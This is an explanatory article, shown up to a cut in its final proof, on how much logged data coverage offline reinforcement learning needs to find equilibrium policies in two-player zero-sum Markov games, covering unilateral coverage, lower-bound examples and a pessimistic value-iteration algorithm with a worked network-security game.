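# How much logged data coverage is needed to learn policies robust against adversaries

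## Games, exploitability and logged data

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of past decisions to learn a policy, or rule for choosing actions, without trying anything new. It suits fields such as medicine and autonomous driving, where live experiments are expensive or dangerous. Most of its theory concerns a single decision-maker in an environment that has no aims of its own. The problem is harder when the record comes from a contest, such as network administrators against intruders, or a chatbot against people trying to make it misbehave. The policy must then hold up against any opponent, including those who behave unlike anyone in the record. Whether the learner can find such a policy depends on which situations the record contains, which researchers call its coverage.

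The usual model of such a contest is the two-player zero-sum Markov game, which goes back to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley. "Zero-sum" means that one player's gain is the other's loss, so the outcome for both can be described by a single number, the payoff, which the defender tries to maximize and the attacker tries to minimize.

### A small security game

Suppose a company's network has two entrances, a mail server and a VPN gateway for remote staff, and only enough people to watch one of them per shift. The defender picks an entrance to watch. At the same moment the attacker picks one to attack. A watched entrance stops every attack. An unwatched VPN gateway stops none, while an unwatched mail server still has a filter that catches half. The defender scores 1 for a blocked attack and 0 otherwise, which gives these expected payoffs for one shift:

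| | Attack mail | Attack VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Watch mail | 1 | 0 |
| Watch VPN | 0.5 | 1 |

The contest lasts two shifts. If the defender blocks the first attack, the network is still clean when the second shift begins. If not, the attacker has a foothold and the defender scores nothing more.

This is a complete Markov game. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) defines such a game as a set of states s, sets of actions a for the defender and b for the attacker, a payoff r(s, a, b), a transition rule P(s′ | s, a, b) that gives the probability of each next state, and a horizon H, the number of steps. Here the states are "clean" and "foothold", each player has two actions, and H = 2. Both the payoff and the next state depend on the joint action (a, b).

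A policy assigns a probability to every action in each state at each step. If the defender plays policy μ and the attacker plays policy ν, the value of the pair, V(μ, ν), is the expected sum of payoffs over all H steps.

### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

A one-step game from Cui and Du's paper is the easiest place to see the remaining definitions at work:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
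| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.75 |

Once one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary one-player problem, whose solution is the best response. The defender's best response is a₁ against b₁ and a₂ against b₂. The attacker wants to minimize the defender's payoff and prefers b₁ in either row. So a₁ and b₁ are best responses to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium. The value of the game is 0.25, because the defender can secure at least that much by playing a₁ and the attacker can hold any defender to at most that much by playing b₁.

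In general the value of the game is

V⋆ = max over μ of min over ν of V(μ, ν) = min over ν of max over μ of V(μ, ν).

The two expressions agree in every zero-sum Markov game, so it makes no difference which player has to commit first. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this benchmark once the opponent has adapted to it:

- exploitability of the defender's policy μ = V⋆ − min over ν′ of V(μ, ν′)
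- exploitability of the attacker's policy ν = max over μ′ of V(μ′, ν) − V⋆

Neither can be negative. Whatever μ the defender chooses, the attacker can answer with the equilibrium policy and keep the payoff at V⋆ or below, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Adding the two gives the Nash gap, in which V⋆ cancels:

Nash gap of (μ, ν) = max over μ′ of V(μ′, ν) − min over ν′ of V(μ, ν′).

The Nash gap is zero exactly when the pair of policies is an equilibrium. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) instead use the larger of the two players' possible gains from changing only their own policy. The two gains add up to the Nash gap, so for a given starting state this measure is between half the gap and the full gap.

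Suppose the players in Cui and Du's game habitually choose a₂ and b₂. The defender receives 0.75, the highest payoff in the table. But an attacker who switches to b₁ reduces that payoff to 0, so a₂ has an exploitability of 0.25, the worst possible for the defender in this game. The attacker's b₂ has an exploitability of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the Nash gap is 0.75. Even years of high scores against the usual opponent would therefore be no evidence that the defender's policy is robust.

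The security game has no equilibrium of this simple kind. In a single shift, if the defender always watches the mail server, the attacker targets the VPN. The defender then prefers to watch the VPN, the attacker returns to mail, and the cycle repeats. The equilibrium therefore has to be mixed, meaning that the players randomise. If the defender watches mail with probability p, the defender's expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.5p against an attack on mail and 1 − p against an attack on the VPN. The defender maximises the smaller of the two by making them equal, at p = 1/3. Both are then 2/3, which is the value of the one-shift game. By a similar calculation, the attacker chooses mail with probability 2/3.

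Always watching mail guarantees the defender 0 and has an exploitability of 2/3. Tossing a fair coin guarantees 0.5 and has an exploitability of 1/6. An attacker who always picks mail has an exploitability of 1/3, because a defender who plays the best response scores 1. If the coin-tossing defender meets this attacker, the Nash gap is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, although their payoff of 0.75 is above the game's value of 2/3.

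The two-shift game can be solved by working backwards. At the start of the second shift, a clean network is worth 2/3 and one where the attacker has a foothold is worth 0. Blocking the first attack is therefore worth 1 now and 2/3 later, which multiplies every entry of the first table by 5/3. The equilibrium probabilities stay the same, and the value of the game becomes 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9. Mistakes compound across shifts. A defender who always watches the VPN can count on only 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75 over two shifts, an exploitability of about 0.36, compared with 1/6 over one shift. This backward procedure, called Nash value iteration, solves any zero-sum Markov game whose rules are known. Chen and colleagues note that there is probably no efficient method of this kind for games in which the players' interests are only partly opposed.

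### The log and what it covers

The learner does not know the game's rules and has only a logged dataset, which it cannot add to. Each entry (s, a, b, r, s′) records the state, each player's action, the payoff and the next state. The behaviour policy is the way of playing that produced these entries, and the learner may not know it.

To compare the log with some other way of playing, the theory uses occupancies. The occupancy d(s, a, b) of a pair of policies is the probability that state s and joint action (a, b) come up at a given step. Dividing the occupancy under a target way of playing by the occupancy under the behaviour policy shows how thinly the log records that situation, relative to how much it matters for the target. The concentrability coefficient is the largest such ratio:

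C is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and joint actions, of d(s, a, b) under the target to d(s, a, b) under the behaviour policy.

By convention 0/0 counts as 0, and a positive number divided by 0 as infinity.

Suppose that in the company's log the defender watched mail in 90% of first shifts and the attacker, independently, chose mail in 80%. With the equilibrium as the target, the comparison looks like this:

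| First shift | Share of log | Share at equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch mail, attack mail | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Watch mail, attack VPN | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Watch VPN, attack mail | 0.08 | 0.44 | 5.6 |
| Watch VPN, attack VPN | 0.02 | 0.22 | 11.1 |

If the first shift were the whole game, C would be 11.1. About 20 in a thousand logged shifts show a watched VPN under attack, compared with about 222 in a thousand shifts of equilibrium play. If no logged attacker had tried the VPN, C would be infinite, and more records from the same attackers would not change that. C cannot fall below 1, because both columns of shares add up to 1, and a value near 1 means that the log already looks like the target. If every situation makes up at least a share m of the log, C is at most 1/m whatever the target, so a log spread evenly over the four rows above would have a C of at most 4.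 Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out the 1/m bound for a single decision-maker in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*.

The coefficient counts situations rather than whole histories, and the difference can be large. An older method, importance sampling, reweights each recorded episode by how much more likely it would have been under the target policy. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) give the example of a process with one state and two actions, logged by choosing actions at random. If the target policy always takes the same action, each step contributes a factor of 2, so after 20 steps the weight on an episode can exceed a million. The ratio of occupancies is still 2, which is intuitively right because the log contains plenty of information about both actions.

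Distribution shift is the mismatch between what the log contains and what a new policy will meet. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the core problem, which is that the behaviour policy may seldom visit the situations that matter most under the optimal policy. The mismatch affects states as well as actions, because different actions lead to different states. In the company's log, an attacker is already inside at the start of the second work shift 22% of the time, compared with 33% under equilibrium play.

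### What suffices for a single decision-maker

Without an attacker, the coverage requirement can be fairly modest. Early analyses, from the 2000s on, required a log that covered every policy the learner might consider, which can be impractical. Jiang and Xie give the example of a decision tree in which every path is a separate policy. With two actions and ten steps there are 1,024 paths, so at least one of them receives no more than 1/1,024 of any log, and the worst coverage coefficient is at least 1,024 however the data was gathered. Around 2021 several groups, including Rashidinejad and colleagues, showed that the log need only cover one good policy if the learner handles uncertainty in the right way.

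For example, suppose a company must choose one of three mail filters based on old scores. Each score is noisy, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Filter | True mean | Records | Average in the log | Penalty | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 2,500 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Y | 0.30 | 4 | 0.95 | 1.66 | −0.71 |
| Z | 0.75 | 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |

A learner who picks the highest average picks Y, which looks best because of four lucky records, and loses 0.50 against X. More data on X and Z would not help. Chen and colleagues show the same problem with two options whose true means are 1 and 0. The log holds one record of the bad option and any number of records of the good one. The good option's average falls below 1 half the time, and the bad option's single record reaches 1 at least 15% of the time, so the expected loss is at least 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for a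 log of any size. The coefficient C for the good option is nearly 1 here, so covering a good policy well does little to help a learner who simply picks the highest average.

The remedy is pessimism: score each option at the low end of what the data allow, and choose the best of these low scores. In the table the penalty is √(2 ln(4k/δ)/n), where k is the number of options, n the number of records of the option in question, and δ the accepted probability that some estimate lies outside its margin, here 5%. With four records the margin is so wide that Y drops out. The rule settles on Z and loses 0.05 against X. It does not find the best filter, but it cannot miss by much. Suppose every true mean lies within its margin, as it does here. The true mean of X exceeds its low score by at most twice its penalty; the chosen filter's low score is at least as high as that of X; and the chosen filter's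 true mean is at least as high as its own low score. Chaining these together,

loss ≤ 2 × penalty on the best option.

This bound does not depend on how well the log covers the other options, although their number appears inside the logarithm. If the best option makes up a share 1/C of N records, its penalty and the loss both shrink like √(C/N). The coefficient is about 5 for X and about 3,100 for Y, and a guarantee for the highest-average rule has to allow for the larger value.

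The same idea applies to decisions made in several steps. The learner works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty wherever records are scarce, so a plan that relies on poorly recorded situations scores low. Chen and colleagues report that with S states and H steps, a number of logged episodes proportional to H³SC/ε² is enough, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the optimal policy. C compares the log with the optimal policy alone, and the learner does not need to know it in advance. In the worst case, no method can succeed with substantially fewer episodes. Jiang and Xie add that if the log misses the best policy but covers a decent one, pessimism yields a policy about as good as the decent one.

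Rashidinejad and colleagues found that copying the most frequent choice in a log does better than pessimism when the best option makes up more than half of the records. The expected loss from copying then falls exponentially with the size of the log. But relying on this method requires knowing that the people in the log mostly chose the best option.

All of this assumes that each filter has one true mean, which more records let us estimate more precisely. In a game, a defender's policy has a different payoff against every attacker, and Cui and Du proved that a log covering only the equilibrium pair is no longer enough.

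## Single-policy, unilateral and full coverage

A log covers a pair of policies if it contains every situation that the pair can produce. In terms of occupancies, whenever d(s, a, b) is positive for the pair at some step, it must also be positive for the behaviour policy at that step. Cui and Du compare three conditions, which differ in the pairs that the log has to cover:

- Single-policy coverage: the log covers one Nash equilibrium (μ⋆, ν⋆).
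- Unilateral coverage: for one Nash equilibrium (μ⋆, ν⋆), the log covers (μ⋆, ν) for every attacker policy ν and (μ, ν⋆) for every defender policy μ.
- Full coverage: the log contains every state with every joint action at every step.

Full coverage is the strongest of the three conditions. It implies unilateral coverage, because a log that contains every situation covers every pair of policies. Unilateral coverage implies single-policy coverage, because "every attacker policy" includes ν⋆. The reverse implications fail. A log can have single-policy coverage without unilateral coverage if it holds only the equilibrium, and unilateral coverage without full coverage if it holds only the equilibrium and all one-sided deviations from it.

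Unilateral coverage refers to infinitely many policies because players may randomise, but only finitely many need to be checked. Cui and Du show that a log that covers every deterministic deviation also covers the randomised ones. A player who randomises is in effect drawing one of several deterministic policies, so they can only reach situations that at least one of those policies reaches.

### One cell, a cross and the whole table

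A one-step game can be written as a table with the defender's actions as rows and the attacker's as columns. If the equilibrium is a single pair of actions, single-policy coverage requires data on only that cell. Unilateral coverage requires data on the equilibrium's whole row and column, because play can land anywhere in the row if only the attacker deviates, and anywhere in the column if only the defender does. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) draws these cells as a cross centred on the equilibrium. With ten actions per player, the cross contains 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 of the 100 cells. The other 81 come up only when both players deviate.

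An example from Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, shows why the cross is a natural place to stop. In this table the log reveals the five cells of a cross and leaves the corners unknown:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | ? | −1 | ? |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | ? | −1 | ? |

Every payoff in the middle row is at least 0, so a₂ guarantees the defender at least 0. Every payoff in the middle column is at most 0, so the defender can get no more than 0 against b₂. The value of the game is therefore 0, and (a₂, b₂) is an equilibrium, whatever the corner payoffs are. This argument requires knowing every payoff in the middle row and column. An unknown payoff in the middle row could be −5, which would make a₂ unsafe, and an unknown payoff in the middle column could be 5, which would give the defender a reason to switch from a₂.

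Unilateral coverage requires more cells when the equilibrium is mixed. If the defender's equilibrium policy uses k of its A actions and the attacker's uses l of its B actions, the data must cover k full rows and l full columns, or kB + lA − kl cells. In a 10 by 10 game, that is 36 cells when each player mixes two actions and 75 when each mixes five.

Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. Its only equilibrium gives each of the three actions a probability of 1/3, so the cross fills the table and unilateral coverage is the same as full coverage. Single-policy coverage is also the same, because two equilibrium players will eventually produce all nine combinations. This also holds in the first shift of the security game, because both players mix both of their actions.

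A practical advantage of full coverage is that anyone can check it by looking for empty cells. Unilateral coverage depends on where the equilibrium lies, which the learner does not know in advance. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) describes this difficulty as circular. But full coverage is rarely possible in practice, according to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026).

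### The unilateral coefficient C⋆

To measure how thinly a log covers the relevant situations, Cui and Du use a version of the concentrability coefficient that takes in all one-sided deviations:

C⋆ = min over equilibria (μ⋆, ν⋆) of the largest ratio of d(s, a, b) under (μ⋆, ν) or (μ, ν⋆) to d(s, a, b) under the behaviour policy,

where "largest" ranges over all policies μ and ν, all steps, all states and all joint actions. In a game with finitely many states and actions, C⋆ is finite exactly when unilateral coverage holds. The minimum at the front means that if a game has several equilibria, the log only has to cover the deviations from one of them.

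In a one-step game with a single-cell equilibrium, a deviating player can reach any given cell in their arm of the cross every time, so each cell in the cross has a target occupancy of 1. The ratio for each cell is therefore 1 divided by its share of the log, and C⋆ is the ratio for the rarest cell in the cross.

| Game | Log | Coefficient for the equilibrium alone | C⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10, single-cell equilibrium | Equilibrium cell only | 1 | infinite |
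| 10 by 10, single-cell equilibrium | Even over the cross | 19 | 19 |
| 10 by 10, single-cell equilibrium | Even over the table | 100 | 100 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Even over the table | 1 | 3 |

Spreading the log evenly over the whole table puts 81% of the records in cells outside the cross, which raises C⋆ from 19 to 100. No log for this game can have a C⋆ below 19, because at least one of the 19 cells in the cross must have a share of 1/19 or less.

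In rock-paper-scissors every cell has a share of 1/9. Against an attacker who always plays rock, an equilibrium defender produces each of the three cells in the rock column a third of the time. No one-sided deviation can make any cell more common than that, so C⋆ is (1/3)/(1/9) = 3. A 3 by 3 game with a single-cell equilibrium has only five cells in its cross, but its C⋆ is at least 5. With mixing, the log must contain more cells, but each can appear less often.

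For a single decision-maker, a perfect log has a coefficient of 1. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that in a game, C⋆ is at least the larger of the two players' numbers of actions, so it exceeds 1 whenever either player has more than one action. In a one-step game, this is because an attacker with B actions can put all of the play into any one column. Each column must then make up at least 1/C⋆ of the log, and the B columns together make up the whole log, so C⋆ is at least B. The same argument with rows shows that C⋆ is at least A, the other player's number of actions. Rock-paper-scissors with an even log has a C⋆ of exactly 3, the lowest possible value for that game.

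The company's log from the first shift of the security game looks worse by this measure than before. At equilibrium, the defender watches mail with probability 1/3 and the attacker chooses mail with probability 2/3. If only one player deviates from equilibrium, the largest share a cell can have is the larger of the two players' equilibrium probabilities for their actions in that cell.

| First shift | Share of log | Largest share under a one-sided deviation | Ratio |
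|---|---|---|---|
| Watch mail, attack mail | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Watch mail, attack VPN | 0.18 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| Watch VPN, attack mail | 0.08 | 0.67 | 8.3 |
| Watch VPN, attack VPN | 0.02 | 0.67 | 33.3 |

If the game is only the first shift, C⋆ is 33.3, three times the coefficient of 11.1 for the equilibrium alone. The worst cell is the same in both calculations. Equilibrium opponents attack the VPN in a third of shifts, but an attacker who has switched to the VPN attacks it in every shift, and the log has to cover that attacker too. The best possible log would have a C⋆ of 7/3, the sum of the shares in the third column before rounding.

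The players' skill is therefore a poor guide to whether their log is useful. If two experts never leave a single-cell equilibrium, their log has an infinite C⋆ however long they play. Players who choose at random fill the whole table, and Zhong and colleagues note that a learner can use such a log to find better policies than the players used.

Because a finite log never matches the behaviour policy's probabilities exactly, *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) also defines the coefficient from actual counts. Once the log is large enough, this empirical version is, with high probability, at most twice the original. The same paper extends unilateral coverage to games with any number of players and partly shared interests, where the log must cover every situation in which at most one player deviates. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning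 for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) extends the definition to games where players have some private information. It again takes the minimum over equilibria, and counts only deviations within a given class of policies.

### Deviations over several steps

In a longer game, a deviation can lead to states that equilibrium play never visits, and unilateral coverage includes those states. One player follows the equilibrium policy throughout, while the other may deviate at any or every step.

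Suppose that in a larger security game the equilibrium attacker only sends phishing emails, and no logged attacker has walked into the building. An attacker who walks in creates a state absent from the log. Unilateral coverage requires records of that state, and of every state that may follow, in which the defender follows the equilibrium policy while the attacker tries each available action. Records of past break-ins do not provide this coverage if the defender always departed from the equilibrium policy.

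How much of a new state's table the log must contain depends on who can bring the state about. Suppose again that each player has one equilibrium action in every state:

- If the attacker can reach the state alone, the log needs the row of the defender's equilibrium action.
- If the defender can reach it alone, the log needs the column of the attacker's equilibrium action.
- If either of them can, or if equilibrium play itself leads there, the log needs the full cross.
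- If it takes deviations by both, the log needs nothing.

The number of situations can grow quickly. In a game with ten actions per player, where every joint action leads to a different new state, the second step has 100 possible states. One lies on the equilibrium path and needs a cross of 19 cells. Each of the nine states reached only if the attacker has deviated needs a row of ten cells, and each of the nine reached only if the defender has deviated needs a column of ten. The total is 19 + 90 + 90 = 199 cells, and the remaining 81 states need no records.

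| Step | Situations in the game | Situations in unilateral coverage | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 199 | 2% |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 0.2% |

With each step, the saving relative to full coverage improves, but the requirement itself grows tenfold. A deviating player can steer the game into any of the 1,999 situations with certainty, so C⋆ is at least 1,999 after only three steps, even for an ideal log.

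This growth stops when different paths lead to the same states. A game with five states per step and a single equilibrium action for each player needs at most 5 × 19 = 95 situations per step, however long it lasts.

The two-shift security game has three tables of four cells each: the first shift, the second shift with a clean network, and the second shift with a foothold. Unilateral coverage requires all four cells in the first two tables, because both players use mixed strategies. Once the attacker has a foothold, the defender scores nothing whatever happens, so any pair of actions can serve as the equilibrium and three cells are enough. The whole game therefore requires 11 of the 12 cells.

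### Two games with the same log

Cui and Du prove that single-policy coverage is insufficient by describing two games that a learner cannot tell apart. The payoffs are the same except in one cell:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The low game is the version with a 0, and the high game is the version with a 1. The low game is the one-step example from the previous section, with its equilibrium at (a₁, b₁) and a value of 0.25. In the high game, a₂ gives the defender a higher payoff than a₁ in either column, so the defender plays a₂. The attacker then prefers b₂, which concedes 0.75, to b₁, which concedes 1. The equilibrium is (a₂, b₂) and the value is 0.75.

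The log contains the three cells on which the games agree, with a third of the records in each. These include the equilibrium of each game, so single-policy coverage holds in both, with a coefficient of only 3. Unilateral coverage requires every cell in a game's cross, which is (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₁) in the low game and (a₂, b₂), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₁) in the high game. The log misses unilateral coverage in both games by one cell, (a₂, b₁).

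Any learner given this log returns a policy for each player. Let p be the probability that its defender plays a₁, and q the probability that its attacker plays b₁. The log looks the same in both games, so p and q cannot depend on the game.

Trying one reply for each side and taking the difference between the two payoffs gives a lower bound on the Nash gap, because a best response does at least as well as any other reply.

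In the low game:

- A defender who replies to the learned attacker with a₁ earns 0.25q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.25q.
- An attacker who replies to the learned defender with b₁ concedes 0.25p + 0 × (1 − p) = 0.25p.
- The Nash gap is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.25q − 0.25p, which equals 0.25(1 − p) + 0.25(1 − q).

In the high game:

- A defender who replies with a₂ earns 1 × q + 0.75(1 − q) = 0.75 + 0.25q.
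- An attacker who replies with b₂ concedes 0.5p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 − 0.25p.
- The Nash gap is therefore at least 0.25p + 0.25q.

The two lower bounds add up to 0.5 for any p and q, so every learner has a gap of at least 0.25 in at least one of the two games.

More records of the same three cells would not help, because the payoffs are fixed and one record of each cell already reveals them. Telling the learner that it faces one of these two games would not help either. Choosing its answer at random also fails, because the two bounds still add up to 0.5 on average. The best a learner can do is hedge by returning a fair coin for each player (p = q = 1/2), which makes the gap exactly 0.25 in both games.

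The bound concerns the two players' exploitabilities taken together, and what the defender alone stands to lose is a separate calculation.

The construction also works for larger games. Cui and Du add defender actions that give the defender 0 against b₁ and b₂, and attacker actions that give the defender 1 against a₁ and a₂, so neither player wants to use them. With ten actions each, the log covers 35 cells evenly, including 18 of the 19 in each game's cross, and the learner still fails because the log lacks (a₂, b₁). Adding steps in which every payoff is 0 extends the construction to longer games. Cui and Du note that the example also applies to games in which players take turns.

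### How the concurrent result differs

Zhong and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. They also use two games that share a log, but their log is much sparser. Both games have three actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. The log contains only the cells (a₂, b₂) and (a₃, b₃), which pay 0 in both games. One cell is the equilibrium of the first game, and the other is the equilibrium of the second. For any pair of learned policies, the Nash gaps in the two games sum to at least 2, so the gap is at least 1 in at least one game.

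*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an even simpler pair of games. The log contains both cells on one diagonal of a 2 by 2 table, and each has a payoff of 0.5 in both games. The other two cells have payoffs of 1 and 0 in one game and 0 and 1 in the other.

| Source | Cells in the log | Cells missing from each cross | Nash gap in at least one game | Range of payoffs |
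|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Du | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.25 or more | 0 to 1 |
| *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 or more | 0 to 1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 1 or more | −1 to 1 |

All three examples show that covering the equilibrium is not enough. The larger gaps come from logs that leave out more, so they are less informative about how much coverage is needed. A log with one cell of a five-cell cross, for example, leaves open whether three or four cells would be enough. Cui and Du's example shows that they would not, since its log lacks only one cell.

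Zhong and colleagues support their claim of necessity with a second theorem, which limits how fast a learner can improve. They prove that for any learning method there is a game and a log for which the average Nash gap is at least a fixed multiple of a quantity they call relative uncertainty. In a one-step game with a single-cell equilibrium and a separate payoff to learn for each cell, this quantity is 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of records of the rarest cell in the cross. It equals 1 if that cell is missing from the log and 0.1 if it appears 99 times.

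The two teams disagree somewhat about what their results establish. Zhong and colleagues write that both papers found the necessary and sufficient condition, using slightly different hard examples. Cui and Du reply that their own paper rules out every weaker condition, while the other does not. Cui and Du's example is more direct evidence on that point. Zhong and colleagues cover a broader family of games, in which payoffs and transitions depend linearly on known features of the situation, so records of one situation can provide information about another.

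### What "necessary" means

Cui and Du call unilateral coverage necessary and sufficient. It is sufficient because in every game where it holds, a pessimistic learner can bring the Nash gap as close to zero as desired with enough data. It is necessary in the sense that, without it, no learner can be guaranteed to succeed in both the low game and the high game. A learner can still succeed in one of them when the log lacks part of the cross. For example, a program that ignores its data and always answers (a₁, b₁) is exactly right in the low game but wrong in the high game.

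The theorem covers every combination of game and log in which at most one deterministic deviation is missing and the density ratios for all the others are at most 2A + 2B, or 8 when each player has two actions. For any learning method, at least one of these combinations leaves a Nash gap of at least 0.25, however large the log is. So a condition based only on which deviations the log contains cannot guarantee success in all games if it allows even one to be missing. Cui and Du add that a different kind of condition might also be minimal, because two conditions may each admit cases that the other excludes.

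Some games can be learned with less than unilateral coverage. If the attacker has only one action, unilateral coverage requires records of every defender action. But the defender is then the only decision-maker, so covering one good option is enough. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about games in which both players have choices. They accept that unilateral coverage is unavoidable in the worst case, but give a 3 by 3 game in which a learner can manage with far fewer records of the deviations than C⋆ would suggest.

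## How pessimistic learning turns coverage into a guarantee

To prove that unilateral coverage is enough, Cui and Du designed Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, an algorithm that finds a near-equilibrium from any sufficiently large log with this coverage. It works backwards from the last step, like the procedure for games with known rules, but keeps two estimates of each situation's value. The defender uses a deliberately low estimate, while the attacker, who wants the payoff to be small, uses a deliberately high one.

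### The algorithm

The log holds n episodes of H steps, and each step pays between 0 and 1. The algorithm randomly splits the episodes into H equal parts and uses a different part for each step. It then goes through these operations for step H, step H − 1 and so on, back to step 1:

1. Count how often each joint action (a, b) occurs in each state s. Call this count n(s, a, b).
2. Estimate the payoff and the probability of each next state from those records. If there are none, set the payoff to 0 and treat all next states as equally likely.
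3. Compute a margin of error, which researchers call a bonus: b(s, a, b) = 4√(H²ι / n(s, a, b)). Here ι is ln(HSAB/δ), δ is the accepted probability of failure, and a count of 0 is treated as 1.
4. For the low estimate, add the estimated payoff to the average low value of the next state and subtract the bonus. For the high estimate, use the average high value and add the bonus. Neither may go below 0 or above the number of steps left, which is the most that those steps can pay.
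5. In each state, arrange the low estimates in a payoff table, with the defender's actions as rows and the attacker's as columns, and find its equilibrium. The value of this table is the state's low value. Do the same with the high estimates.

Each table is a one-step zero-sum game, which can be solved quickly by linear programming. The learned defender uses the defender's equilibrium strategies from the low tables, and the learned attacker uses the attacker's equilibrium strategies from the high tables. The other two sets of strategies are not part of the output, although the proof uses one of them.

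The algorithm does not use C⋆, the behaviour policy or the location of the equilibrium, so a learner can run it without knowing whether the log has unilateral coverage.

### One step by hand

In this example, the algorithm has finished the second shift of the two-shift security game and is now working on the first. For the second shift, it gave a clean network a low value of 0.60 and a high value of 0.72 (the true value is 0.67), and a network with a foothold a low value of 0 and a high value of 0.05. The log has 5,000 records for the first shift, in the same proportions as before.

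The bonus in the formula is very conservative. With δ = 5%, it is about 19/√n(s, a, b) in this game, so a cell with 100 records would have a bonus of 1.9, when the maximum total reward for the whole game is 2. This example uses 1/√n(s, a, b) instead to keep the numbers readable.

| First shift | Records | Share blocked | Bonus | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch mail, attack mail | 3,600 | 1 | 0.017 | 1.58 | 1.74 |
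| Watch mail, attack VPN | 900 | 0 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Watch VPN, attack mail | 400 | 0.49 | 0.050 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Watch VPN, attack VPN | 100 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.50 | 1.82 |

In the third row, a blocked attack is worth 1 now and at least 0.60 later, so the low estimate is 0.49 × 1.60 − 0.05 = 0.73. The high estimate is 0.49 × 1.72 + 0.51 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.92. The second row's low estimate would be negative, so the algorithm raises it to 0.

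In the low table, the equilibrium defender watches mail with probability 0.33, and the value is 1.01. In the high table, the equilibrium attacker chooses mail with probability 0.68, and the value is 1.21. In the true game, these probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, and the value is 10/9, or about 1.11.

If the bonuses are large enough for the proof to apply, the Nash gap is at most the difference between the two values at the start of the game, which is 0.20 here. The learner can compute this difference from the log alone.

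This also makes missing data visible. In the two games that share a log with the cell (a₂, b₁) missing, the algorithm puts 0 in that cell of the low table and 1 in that cell of the high table, even with unlimited records of the other three cells. It then returns a₁ for the defender with a low value of 0.25, and b₂ for the attacker with a high value of 0.75. The Nash gap of this pair is exactly 0.5 in both games, the difference between the two values. The coin-tossing hedge has half that gap, so pessimism is not the best response to missing coverage, but it does let the learner detect the problem.

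Gaps outside the cross don't cause this problem. In Zhong and colleagues' 3 by 3 table, the algorithm would fill the four unknown corners with −1 for the defender and 1 for the attacker. The defender still picks a₂, the attacker still picks b₂, and both values are 0.

### The proof in three moves

The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no estimate is off by more than its bonus. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent records can stray from the true mean. The inequality does not apply if the quantity being averaged was computed from the same records, so the algorithm splits the log and computes the next state's value from the parts for later steps. That value is therefore independent of the records for the current step.

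The argument below is for the defender, and the attacker's is the same with the signs reversed. Here μ̂ is the learned defender, V_low is the low value at the start of the game, and ν̂ is the attacker's half of the equilibria of the low tables. The algorithm does not return ν̂.

**The low estimate never exceeds what the learned policy guarantees**, so V_low ≤ min over ν of V(μ̂, ν). After the last step no reward remains, so the claim holds there. Suppose it holds from the next step onwards. In every cell of the current table, the bonus outweighs any overestimate, so the low estimate is at most what μ̂ guarantees from that joint action onwards. The algorithm's value for the table is what μ̂ earns against the worst attacker for that table, so the real worst-case attacker cannot push μ̂ below this value in the low table. The real payoffs are at least as high as the low ones, so μ̂ earns at least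 this value in the real game too. The claim therefore holds for the current step and, by repeating the argument back to the first step, for the whole game.

In the worked example, the learned defender blocks at least 66% of first attacks, whichever entrance the attacker picks. If the second-shift policy guarantees its low value of 0.60, the two shifts together guarantee at least 0.66 × 1.60 = 1.06, above the low value of 1.01.

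**The shortfall is at most twice the bonuses along a certain path of play.** The equilibrium defender μ⋆ earns at least V⋆ against any attacker, including ν̂. By the first move, μ̂ guarantees at least V_low. Therefore

exploitability of μ̂ ≤ V(μ⋆, ν̂) − V_low.

The right-hand side compares real payoffs with low estimates. In the low tables μ̂ is a best response to ν̂, so replacing μ̂ by μ⋆ cannot raise the low value. Both sides of the comparison can then use the same players, μ⋆ and ν̂, and at each step they differ by at most two bonuses: one that the algorithm subtracted and one for a possible error in the estimate. Adding up over the steps gives

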